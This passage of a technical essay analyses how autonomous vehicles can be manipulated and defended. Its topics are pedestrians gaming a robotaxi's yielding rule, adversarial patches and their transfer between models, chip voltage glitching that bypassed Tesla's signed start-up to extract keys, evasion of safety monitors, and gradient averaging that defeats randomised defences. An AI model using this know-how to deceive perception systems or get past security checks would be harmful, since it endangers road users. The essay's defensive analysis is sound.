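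(2/3)⁸ = 256/6,561 ≈ 3.9%.

After eight yields, the observer has good reason to doubt the claim. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how far he trusted the maker to begin with, so it isn't simply 3.9%. If he was 90% sure of the claim and otherwise expected the car always to yield, his initial estimate of μ was only 0.3. That is below the threshold of one third, so the claim never deterred him.

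The maker could claim instead that its cars refuse to yield half the time. With the same 90% trust, the pedestrian's estimate of μ starts at 0.45, and he stays on the pavement. His odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1 and halve each time he sees a car yield. After three yields they are 9 to 8, so he is about 53% sure of the claim and puts μ at about 0.26, which is no longer enough to deter him. A more alarming claim deters more people at first but fails sooner, because each yield is stronger evidence against it.

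It takes many more observations to cast doubt on a claim that refusals are very rare. In the earlier example, the man who dreads injury 10,000 times as much as he enjoys stopping the car had a threshold of one in 5,001. A claimed refusal rate that low would become as doubtful as the one-in-three claim is after eight yields only after about 16,200 yields in a row. No individual will watch that many, but a fleet that provides 500,000 paid rides a week would produce them within a week if someone stepped into the road on just one ride in thirty. People don't need a published tally, because a robotaxi that deliberately drove at a pedestrian would be in the news, and they can reasonably treat the absence of such news as evidence.

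These calculations assume that the scenes are alike and that the rule stays the same. Watching cars stop at a quiet crossing reveals less about what they do at night in heavy traffic, and a software update can make old observations obsolete. But a manipulator can predict the car's response in the scene he has in mind without reconstructing the rule, and his knowledge remains valid if an update doesn't change how the car yields. Makers also reveal some parameters themselves. For example, the recordings that Waymo released to researchers let outsiders measure how closely its cars follow other vehicles and how much room they leave.

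Almeshekah and colleagues would call the false claim about refusals "naive deception", which stops working once the attacker has learned how the system behaves. Under full deception, the attacker could not tell the false behaviour from the real behaviour even after many encounters. To achieve this, the car would sometimes have to actually refuse to yield, and the maker would lose the advantage of secrecy, which was that the car never takes the worse action.

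Bluffing can also weaken the signals that other drivers rely on. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) models a human driver who wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car with an external display that tells other drivers what the car intends to do. A well-meant false message could make the encounter safer in 40 of 484 cases (8.3%). In a driving simulator, however, the display made encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in it. The participants were ordinary drivers, not manipulators, and a carmaker that bluffed would lose the trust of such drivers.

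### Attacks on a model the attacker has never seen

Secrecy is more likely to help against deceptive inputs, because an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which inputs will fool it. Without the weights, an attacker can still calculate inputs that fool a different network, and these may also fool the target. Researchers call this transfer, and it limits the protection a maker gets from keeping its weights secret.

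Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, trained three networks to choose a steering angle from a photograph of the road. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they had full knowledge of the target network, four of their five methods succeeded about 98% of the time on average, and the fifth 36%. For the three methods that allowed it, they then tried altered images or attack generators built for one network on the others. The average success rate fell to about 4%. They concluded that makers should keep the details of their networks confidential.

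This is evidence for secrecy, but it has two limits. One combination of attack method and networks succeeded 30% of the time, so an attacker who happened to choose the right stand-in network would do far better than average. Deng and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had already planted malware in the car to alter the images before they reached the network. An attacker with that much access might also be able to read the network, which would end its secrecy.

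Work on newer systems partly confirms the result. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that score a fixed set of possible trajectories and drive the one with the highest score. With full access, they succeeded against all four and caused collisions in about 26% to 51% of scenarios. The attacks hardly transferred between planners with different architectures, though they transferred partially within one family. *UniAda* (2026) also found weak transfer for all three attack methods it compared, even though its two driving models, CILRS and CILR, are closely related. One explanation, from *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), is that these attacks tend to depend on the image regions and gradients that matter to one particular model.

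*Beyond Crash* (2026) considered an attacker who has one version of a driving model while the victim's car runs another, as might happen after a software update. The two versions used the same type of image-processing network but differed in later stages. The deceptive patches scored 100% on one of the paper's success measures, and on another they did about as well as when the attacker knew the victim's weights. If this holds more generally, a maker whose model leaks can't restore secrecy with a routine update.

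*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports robust transfer between models and states that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, a very common type of neural network. But the method also assumes access to the gradients of the target's Transformer, which describe how its internal signals change with each pixel. An outsider wouldn't normally have those for a secret network, but might be able to approximate them if the maker had built on a publicly available one.

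In *Challenger* (2025), whole driving scenes also transferred between models. The researchers generated difficult scenes, selected those suited to defeating one driving model and tested them on three others, repeating this for each of four models. A substantial share of the scenes made the other models fail too. Some of them may simply be hard for any driver, but secrecy about a maker's own weights won't stop outsiders from finding those scenes.

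All of these experiments used research models, so they don't show how well a commercial robotaxi would resist such attacks. They do suggest that secrecy helps a maker more when attackers can't obtain a network similar to its own.

### Copying a model from its outputs

An attacker who can't get the weights may try to copy the network. Deng and colleagues describe how he gives the target many inputs, records its outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. He can then calculate attacks on the substitute. They cite research showing that outsiders can extract information from neural networks and call for protection against such extraction, but their own experiments used independently trained networks, not copies.

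Copying a robotaxi's network by watching the car from the street would be difficult. An observer can film the path the car takes, but doesn't have the exact camera and lidar readings that led to it and can't submit thousands of test images. Someone who extracts the software from a car's computer faces neither problem.

Even a copy that drives like the original may not share its weaknesses. Deng and colleagues trained all three networks on the same recordings for the same task, yet attacks rarely transferred between them. They suggest that networks of this kind may fit the same data in different ways. This result is only suggestive, because a substitute trained on the target's own outputs might resemble it more closely. Gaming the decision rule takes only a rough idea of how the vehicles behave, which anyone can get by watching a few robotaxis.

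### What secrecy costs other people

Secrecy also keeps out researchers who would have reported what they found. Hoepman and Jacobs give the example of Diebold, which had kept the source code of its voting machines closed. After some of the code appeared on the internet, researchers found serious programming errors and security vulnerabilities. Keeping the code closed had prevented voters and election officials from judging the risk. Leaks also help attackers. When parts of the Windows NT source code became public, someone published the first exploit based on it within days. A carmaker that relies on secrecy could face both problems if its code leaked, because attackers could then search for flaws that no outside researcher had looked for.

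People injured by a car's decision have a more personal interest in the rule. If a robotaxi leaves the road and hurts its passenger, the maker may say that this was the least harmful option. In the running example, the passenger's lawyer would need to know that the car estimated the expected harm at 0.25 for leaving the road and 0.5 for staying on it, and how it arrived at those figures. Without this information, a court would find it hard to tell a correct decision from a bad estimate, or to establish how a malicious pedestrian had caused the decision. Osório and Pinto leave the pedestrian's punishment to the courts, so this difficulty is a drawback for their own proposal.

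Secrecy can also conflict with duties to disclose safety information to regulators or the public, and a company may have mixed motives for resisting disclosure. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes between hiding information from attackers and hiding it from competitors. A company might withhold the same document for either reason, but the security argument applies to much less information. It is reasonable for model weights, given the evidence on transfer, but weak for a description of how the cars treat people in the road, which anyone can observe. A company that wants to withhold that description is more plausibly protecting a trade secret.

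A company can resolve part of the conflict by showing the rule to a regulator or a court in confidence, which gives would-be manipulators no new information. The public still has to trust whoever reviewed the rule. Hoepman and Jacobs add that independent evaluations of closed software are expensive and therefore rare, and that each applies only to the version evaluated. A robotaxi company that updates its software often would need a new evaluation each time.

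## Access control over software, data and commands

Access control limits who may read, change or command the decision system, through technical and organisational measures. A manufacturer that wants to keep its model weights secret must restrict access to the computers that store them. Access control matters even when the manufacturer has no secrets to protect, because an intruder who can rewrite the decision rule can manipulate the vehicle's decisions without having to predict them.

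In the earlier example of the steep drop, the car stayed on the road because it put the passengers' loss at 3. If an intruder resets that loss to 1, the car wrongly calculates that leaving the road does less harm, and leaves it. The decision would look correct in the car's records, but the expected harm would actually have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. A neural network may have no such number to reset, but an intruder could replace its weights. Papernot (2018) argues in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that a model can be no more secure than the system that hosts it.

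### Start-up, updates and keys

Secure start-up prevents an intruder from permanently replacing the driving software. When the computer powers on, it first runs a small program that the chip's maker built in and nobody can alter. This program checks the digital signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the driving software and the model weights. A digital signature is a number that a file's maker computes from the file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing even one character of the file makes the check fail. If an intruder edits the decision rule in the car's storage, the computer will not run it at the next start.

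A signature doesn't hide the file, so a maker that wants secrecy has to encrypt it. A check at start-up also doesn't catch an intruder who later takes over a running program. A car could compare its code with the maker's reference copy during the journey, but Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that it can't do this in a tunnel. They suggest making the code read-only whenever the car is out of contact.

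Signed updates apply the same check to software that arrives over the air, which stops an intruder from sending the car a fake update. Packt's *Secure software updates* describes a process that starts with the manufacturer's code-signing service. The manufacturer restricts which employees can use its update servers and divides privileges among them. It then sends the package over a protected connection, and the car authenticates the package before reprogramming anything.

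A valid signature shows only that the maker once approved the software. An attacker could therefore try to install an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets United Nations rules for approving vehicles' cybersecurity, lists this kind of downgrade as a threat. The usual defence is for the car to refuse any version older than the one it has. But the car must also be able to recover from a failed installation, which Intecs Solutions (2021) lists as a requirement for over-the-air updates. It may therefore need to accept an old version after a failed installation but reject the same version at other times.

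A car uses secret keys to prove its identity to its maker and to other vehicles. A hardware security module, which is a separate chip or an isolated part of one, stores these keys and does the calculations that need them. The main computer sends the module a message and gets back a signature, but never receives the keys. An intruder who controls the main computer can therefore misuse the car's identity while in control, but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. The key that signs updates should not be in the car, since the car needs only the matching public key to check them.

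This protection is weaker against someone who owns the car. Higgins and colleagues note that anyone can buy an autonomous vehicle, so its hardware has limited physical protection. An attacker with enough time can sometimes work out a key from physical traces of the chip's activity.

### Networks, remote staff and other vehicles

A car has several internal networks. The entertainment system may be connected to the internet, while other networks carry commands to the brakes and steering. Network separation puts a gateway between them that passes only permitted messages, so an intruder who gets in through a music app can't send a braking command.

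Access control through a gateway works only if the gateway is secure. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Over-the-Air* (2018) reported a remote compromise of Tesla's gateway and its Autopilot computer, which runs the driver-assistance software. The researchers moved from the central display's computer to the Autopilot computer and bypassed signature checks. The case is old and is weak evidence about today's Teslas, but it shows that several of these barriers can fail in a single attack.

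Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who can advise or direct a car that can't work out how to proceed. Authentication stops a stranger from posing as the company. Before the car accepts anything from the staff, it and the control centre can each prove their identity by signing a fresh random number. Each command then carries a cryptographic code and a serial number, so the car can reject any command that was altered on the way or recorded and sent again.

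A car can't detect whether an employee with a valid login is dishonest or has been tricked. UNECE's regulation therefore requires makers to give people only the access they need for their role, and to log how they use it. A maker can also limit what any command can do, for example by programming the car to reject a path that its own sensors show is occupied.

Certificates similarly protect the messages that cars broadcast to each other about their position, speed or a hazard ahead. Each message carries a signature and a certificate showing that a recognised authority enrolled the sender. The receiving car checks both, which stops an outsider from inventing a vehicle or altering a real vehicle's message.

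One device may also pose as many vehicles (a Sybil attack). A false traffic jam is more convincing if 20 cars seem to report it. An authority can limit this by giving each device few certificates, but a car that always used the same one would be easy to track. Systems that protect privacy therefore give each car several certificates to switch between, and a corrupted device could use these to appear as several cars at once.

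### What the UN regulations require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes these protections part of the approval that a vehicle needs before sale in countries that apply the regulation. The current text took effect on 10 January 2025. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers, motorcycles and similar light vehicles if they have at least one electronic control unit (a small computer that runs vehicle functions). According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has applied the regulation to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small production runs.

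The vehicle maker must first show an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities by which it finds and handles risks. The system must cover development, production and the years after production ends. The authority's certificate is valid for at most three years.

For each type of vehicle, the maker then assesses the risks against a list of threats in the regulation. The list includes theft of keys, fake updates, misuse of access by staff and falsified settings for functions such as the brakes. The maker has to adopt and test mitigations in proportion to the risks. The authority checks the documents, tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle and can refuse approval.

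After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year on what it has found and whether the protections still work. An authority that is not satisfied can withdraw the maker's certificate.

The regulation requires makers to verify the authenticity of messages and use secure update procedures, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design. ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard, provides much of the method. Under it, a maker identifies what an attacker might want to damage or steal, works out the possible routes of attack, rates the harm and difficulty of each, and decides how to treat the resulting risk. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes the regulation and the standard as closely matched, and recommends clause 7 of the standard for dividing responsibility between makers and suppliers. That division matters because only the vehicle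 maker can obtain approval under the regulation, even if a supplier wrote the vulnerable code.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates for cars, buses, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit them, and has been in force since January 2021. It requires the maker to record the purpose of each update, the functions it may affect and whether it changes anything that an authority has approved. The maker must also confirm that the update passed its tests and that installation will be safe and secure. The numbers that identify the approved software also need protection against tampering, because an inspector relies on them to tell which version a car is running. ISO 24089, published in 2023, is the corresponding engineering standard.

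Both regulations are changing. The UN's World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation No. 156 in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2025) and its *UN R156* record. In September 2026 a working party approved a draft clarifying the scope of Regulation No. 155, and the draft goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). A UN task force considered proposals on the remote operation of automated vehicles in April 2026, so the requirements for remote staff may become more specific.

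### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries apply these regulations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead restricted vehicle technology by supplier, targeting companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The rule covers the systems that let a car communicate externally, such as cellular and Wi-Fi modules, and the software that lets it drive without a person (BIS, 2025). BIS's stated reason is that the Chinese or Russian authorities could compel these companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

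The software restrictions have applied since 17 March 2026 to vehicles from model year 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026). Importers and manufacturers must declare at least 60 days in advance that they have investigated their supply chains. Restrictions on communications hardware follow with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year. Makers under Chinese or Russian control face a wider ban, which covers their connected cars even if the restricted parts come from elsewhere. According to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports sales of connected vehicles and systems*, these makers also may not offer commercial services with automated vehicles in the United States, which would rule out a robotaxi service.

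The rule does not cover cars already on the road or vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, including heavy driverless lorries. BIS has also issued three general authorisations, which allow some imports without individual permission, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*.

Excluding a supplier reduces the risk that it will abuse its access. Signatures can't do this, because a supplier's hidden back door arrives inside software that the maker has signed. But the origin of code is a poor guide to its quality, and an American supplier that stores its keys carelessly would still be allowed. The exemption for older code could also leave flaws in place. According to Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*, makers may keep code developed before 17 March 2026 if no company linked to China or Russia has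 modified it since, so the programmers who know that code best can't repair it without ending the exemption.

### The TU Berlin attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, researchers from TU Berlin reported breaking into the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot only assists a driver, but its computer uses the same protections that a driverless car needs. According to Keysight (2024), the team obtained the unit from a recent car. A security system in Tesla's own chip controlled the start-up and checked the signatures on all the software loaded after it.

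The team got past this start-up check by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. Christian Werling, one of the researchers, had explained the method earlier that year, when they used it on Tesla's entertainment computer. In Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, he says the processor skips an instruction and accepts the altered code. The attacker does not need to forge a signature, because the check is itself a program and protects the car only if the chip carries out every step.

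In Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the researchers report that they gained full control of the system and could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also extracted cryptographic keys, including one unique to that unit that identified it to Tesla's servers. They worked on hardware in their possession and did not report taking over a car in traffic or any other car in the fleet.

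Access control can protect the fleet's commands even if it fails to keep the driving software secret. A stolen key unique to one car should let an attacker impersonate only that car, and Tesla could stop accepting the key. But the driving software is largely the same in every car of a given model, so breaking into one computer could expose the software for all of them. Experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest that an attacker with the weights would also be much better placed to design deceptive inputs.

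Newer hardware may not have solved the problem. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, covers Tesla's hardware 4 as well as the hardware 3 in the original report. The weakness is in how a chip responds to its power supply, so an ordinary software update can probably make an attack harder but not remove the cause. The EU now applies Regulation No. 155 to existing types of car. Makers there have to consider the risk that someone will extract keys or add unauthorised hardware, but their mitigations need only be proportionate, and few makers could justify the cost of stopping every owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

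### What access control cannot check

An autonomous vehicle has to accept light, sound and radar reflections from anyone, and none of these carries a digital signature. Higgins and colleagues note that physical attacks can bypass authentication and encryption because they act before the data reaches those protections. Even perfect access control would therefore not change what a malicious pedestrian can expect to gain by stepping into the road.

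The man who trapped Doug Fulop in a Waymo had no access to the car's software or its remote-assistance channel, so better authentication would not have helped. Regulation No. 155 doesn't address this problem either, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components.

Access control also can't establish that a message from an authorised sender is true. Suppose another vehicle sends the car approaching the steep drop a correctly signed message describing the roadside as level ground. The signature proves who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the description is accurate. If the car accepts this description and sets the passengers' loss at 1, it leaves the road just as it did when the intruder changed the number.

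Such a message could come from a faulty sensor, a dishonest owner or a thief. Higgins and colleagues warn that someone who steals a private key can sign malicious data so that it looks genuine. Even if the key is safe, an owner can falsify a measurement before the car signs it. UNECE's list of threats includes replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one and holding a magnet near a magnetic field sensor. The certificate later identifies which enrolled sender to exclude, but at least one car may already have acted on the message.

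The same weakness can affect a fleet that learns from its own journeys. Higgins and colleagues explain that if an attacker controls a large share of the cars, their false data may look true because so many vehicles report the same thing. Capturing the cars one at a time would be slow, but a shared key or a compromised update server would make it much easier to control many of them.

### What it costs

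Much of the expense is engineering work such as special chips, risk assessments, supplier contracts and years of monitoring. Under Regulation No. 155, the maker's duties continue until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working party what should happen to vehicle safety when a manufacturer shuts down and can't meet such duties. This could realistically happen to a robotaxi start-up, and its cars could be left with locked software that nobody is authorised to repair.

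Controls on updates also delay good changes. If people discover a new way to make a car stop, the maker may want to adjust the decision rule that day. Under Regulation No. 156, it first has to document the change, test it and establish whether it affects an existing approval. Some delay is justified, because a badly tested update can cause the same fault in every car at once. Delay does the most harm when the change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using.

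Access controls that keep out attackers also keep out independent mechanics and researchers. The TU Berlin team presented its attack partly as a way to recover camera recordings and other sensor data that could help investigate crashes. The team objected that Tesla's protection of its code from competitors also kept this evidence from third parties. Regulation No. 155 leaves other laws to decide who should have access. A manufacturer could give investigators and repairers their own limited credentials, but each would be one more that an attacker could steal.

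If all of Waymo's driverless vehicles shared one secret identification key, an attacker who extracted it from one car could impersonate any of them. Giving each car its own key avoids this, but the authority to sign updates is harder to divide because the whole fleet has to accept the same software. An attacker who gained that authority could send every car a changed decision rule with a valid signature.

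Makers can reduce the danger from a stolen signing key by requiring more than one key. Uptane, a framework for securing vehicle updates, uses an Image repository to authenticate the software and a Director repository to specify what each vehicle should install. A control unit with enough computing power checks signatures from both. A simpler unit may be able to check only the Director's signature, so an attacker who has the Director's key and can reach the unit could make it install malicious software. Replacing the stolen key would also be difficult because, according to Uptane's *Best practices*, these simpler units have "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key".

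## Checking inputs and training against deceptive scenes

Access control cannot stop anyone from showing a car a misleading scene, so the car has to check whether the scene is believable or interpret it correctly despite the deception. If someone stands a painted figure in the road in the running example, the car takes it for a pedestrian and leaves the road, although staying would have hurt nobody. The deceiver loses nothing if the car takes Action I and hits the painted board (*d* = 0). That raises the deterrence threshold to 1, so uncertainty about the car's response won't deter him, and the car has to recognise the figure as a fake.

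### How a false scene becomes a wrong decision

A single bad camera frame rarely changes what a car does, because the system tracks each object over several frames before predicting where it will go. An error usually has to persist and look plausible to affect the planner.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, produced such an error with a fixed camouflage pattern on another vehicle. As the angle of view changes, the car's detector places that vehicle a little further to one side in each frame. Because of this drift, the predictor wrongly forecasts a cut-in and the planner brakes. The team rendered the pattern onto recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested three camera-based detectors with two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The average displacement was only 0.52 m by the third frame, but it caused hard braking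 (at least 3 m/s²) in 55.3% of cases with one set and 62.2% with the other.

The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% is weaker evidence, because the team measured it on the same eight scenes it had used to optimise the pattern. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector. A pattern made for one detector moved the vehicle by at most 0.13 m when used against another.

Ordinary perception scores can stay high even when perception errors make the planner fail. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for such errors. In a right-turn scenario, the search found small errors in position and orientation, followed by a few missed detections (0.074%) just before the collision. Improving a system's average perception score may therefore leave these failures unfixed.

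An attacker can also target the predictor. In an example from *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024), an autonomous vehicle follows a human driver and plans to continue at the same speed. When the attacker alters an image that the predictor uses, the autonomous vehicle plans to stop instead. On a freeway, a vehicle behind could then run into it.

### Harmless objects and over-cautious rules

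A car can also perceive everything correctly and still stop for no good reason. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, built a testing tool called PlanFuzz to find planning rules that cause this. They defined situations in which a car should keep going, such as when every stationary object is outside its lane. PlanFuzz then generated objects that fit those situations and searched for arrangements that made the planner stop anyway, using the program's internal values to measure how close each attempt came to causing a stop.

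The team used PlanFuzz to test three planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, and found nine previously unknown flaws. Starting from scenes in which the flaws were known to be discoverable, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find one. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

One flaw comes down to simple arithmetic. Apollo kept a buffer of 0.4 m from stationary objects, including objects outside the lane. If there are boxes just beyond both edges of a 2.7 m lane, the usable width is

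2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 m.

Apollo assumed a vehicle width of 2.11 m, so it treated an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car would stop permanently. Autoware's 1.2 m buffer was a similar flaw. The researchers manually drove a real car past a box and a bin and ran the recorded lidar data through Autoware, which produced a stop decision in every frame.

Comparing sensors would not have helped, because the boxes were exactly where the sensors placed them. The decision rule itself has to change. Of the nine flaws Wan and colleagues found, only one was probably a coding mistake. The other eight came from cautious settings or cautious assumptions about what other road users intend. A smaller buffer would get the car moving again but also bring it closer to real obstacles. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows, since a slow car needs less room, but they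 did not build one.

*Natural Adversaries* (2024) describes a search for layouts of bins, billboards and greenery that follow road-design rules but cause a perception error that makes the car break a traffic law. Ordinary objects can therefore disrupt perception as well as planning.

*SafePlanner* (2026) reports an Apollo fault that can occur without a deceptive object. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and at a stop sign it removes the wall only while it classifies the scene as a stop-sign scene. If Apollo recalculates the route after the car's front has crossed the stop line, it reclassifies the scene as ordinary lane-following and the car fails to move off. PlanFuzz tests for the same symptom, but here the cause is a logic error rather than a generous safety margin.

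### Comparing sensors, frames and physical limits

A car with several types of sensor can check whether their readings agree. Lidar measures distance directly, so its readings should conflict with those of a camera that has misjudged a camouflaged vehicle's position. The maker has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses one real obstacle in 100 and reports a nonexistent obstacle in one clear scene in 100, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it will miss one real obstacle in 10,000 but brake needlessly in about 2% of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it will brake needlessly in one clear scene in 10,000 but miss about 2% of real obstacles.

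An attacker can also make different sensors err at the same time. Ju and colleagues cite earlier work on objects that neither camera nor lidar detects, and on attacks that defeat a multi-sensor system by targeting only one sensor. They expect sensor fusion and consistency checks to reduce the problem but not remove it, though they did not test any defences.

Some of the best recent results for a consistency check come from robot arms. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence that compares the camera image with readings from the robot's own body sensors and intervenes when the two conflict. In simulations with 100 episodes for each group of tasks, the robot completed 0% to 7% of its tasks under three different attacks without the defence and 42% to 73% with it. Its performance in unattacked scenes held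 up. A car could similarly compare the motion in its camera images with its wheel speed and steering. This might expose an image that distorts the car's estimate of its own movement, but not a convincing false pedestrian. An attacker who knew of the check would also try to keep the two sources in agreement, and that attack would be harder to withstand than one that ignores the check.

Checking consistency over time removes errors that appear and vanish. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to test how much persistence matters. Their target was Simlingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. Two simulated pedestrians wore shirts printed with a pattern optimised to make a detector report a stop sign. When the pair stood still, the car never came to a full stop for the false sign in ten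 runs. When they walked along the pavement and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs, whereas one pedestrian alone never made it stop.

The car also stopped in three runs out of ten when the walking pair wore an unaltered picture of a flower, and in one when they wore plain shirts. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 for the difference between walking and standing, but about 0.14 for the difference between the optimised pattern and plain shirts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of persistence than for an effect of the pattern.

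Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose Simlingo because it was the only one of the 27 agents they considered that reliably obeyed stop signs. An agent that ignores stop signs would be immune to this attack but unsafe on the road. The researchers didn't test a defence, but a physical plausibility check looks promising because real stop signs don't move along the pavement.

Plausibility checks compare an object's size, speed and acceleration with what is possible for an object of that type. *That Person Moves Like a Car*, a 2023 paper cited by Ju and colleagues, describes a detector that uses an object's behaviour over space and time to catch misclassifications. Ju and colleagues' own false cut-in would probably pass such checks, because real drivers cut in every day. The checks restrict an attacker to believable scenes, but those may be enough to make a cautious car brake.

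### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs altered to mislead it. If θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer, training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)].

The inner step finds the change δ, within a permitted size, that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Each training step takes longer because the maker has to compute an attack first, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

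Adversarial training has survived testing better than most defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences with full knowledge of how each one worked. An adversarially trained network still classified 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, while six of the other eight defences fell below 10%. The training does protect the network, but a car that misread half of its attacked scenes would still be easy to deceive.

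The protection also depends on the kinds of changes used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against one measure of change is only slightly more robust under others. A maker that trains its cars against faint changes across the whole image cannot assume that the cars will withstand a bold pattern on a shirt.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes retraining only the part of a robot's model that encodes images. Before retraining, patches raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, by about 75% relative to clean images. Even a random patch did considerable damage, so a fair test has to measure resistance to an attack separately from resistance to clutter. The approach might suit driving agents such as Simlingo, which also build on vision and language models, but results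 from robot arms don't show how well it works in traffic.

### A safety monitor beside the planner

A maker can also have a much simpler program, called a monitor, check each path a learned planner proposes. The monitor applies a few fixed rules, for example that the path must not cross a detected object and that the car must always be able to stop in time. If the path breaks a rule, the monitor substitutes a safe fallback, usually braking.

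At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the car needs a stopping distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is about 23 m. The monitor would reject any plan to keep driving at that speed toward a stationary obstacle less than 23 m away, regardless of the neural network's output. Engineers can also inspect such a rule line by line.

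The monitor is only as reliable as its information about the scene. If it uses the same detections as the planner, a patch that hides a pedestrian from the planner also hides her from the monitor, so the monitor needs its own sensor or detector. It also protects mainly against deceptions meant to cause a collision. A monitor that can only brake will help an attacker who wants the car to stop for a painted figure. The flaws that PlanFuzz found were in hand-written rules much like the monitor's, so a maker should also test the monitor for needless stops.

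### Random transformations and switching between models

A maker can randomise how the car processes a scene, as distinct from the action it then takes. One method is to shrink, stretch or shift each image at random before the network processes it. This is meant to make a pattern that an attacker has tuned to one version of the image fail on another.

Athalye and colleagues tested this idea on a defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, on images the network had originally classified correctly. They had dismissed an attack over a much larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over the randomness. If *t* is a random transformation and *f* is the network's output, then

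gradient of the average of *f*(*t*(*x*)) = average of the gradients of *f*(*t*(*x*)).

The gradient shows which changes to the image will move the output towards the attacker's goal. A gradient from one random draw may be misleading for the next, but averaging the gradients from several draws reveals changes that work for most draws. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten trials.

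The accuracy of a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network also fell to 0% when the researchers averaged gradients over just ten random draws at each step. Random cropping and rescaling failed in the same way. Seven of the nine defences relied on making gradients hard to use, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

The attacker in these tests knew how the defence chose its random numbers but not which numbers it would draw. This didn't stop the attack, because one altered image worked for almost every draw. Patterns used on the street must already work from many distances and angles, so the camouflage and the printed shirts were both optimised over random transformations. A little extra resizing inside the car would therefore probably add little protection.

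Switching between models at random may do more against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. If a car picks one of three detectors at random for each frame, a camouflage that fools only one of them, and has to work in three consecutive frames, would succeed once in 27 attempts. Ju and colleagues found weak transfer between detectors, which makes it plausible that a camouflage would fool only one. But an attacker who knows all three can look for a pattern that fools them together, and Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their best component. Small disagreements between the detectors could also make a real vehicle appear to jump from frame to frame.

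### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the input this answer can withstand. The certified radius is

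*R* = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)].

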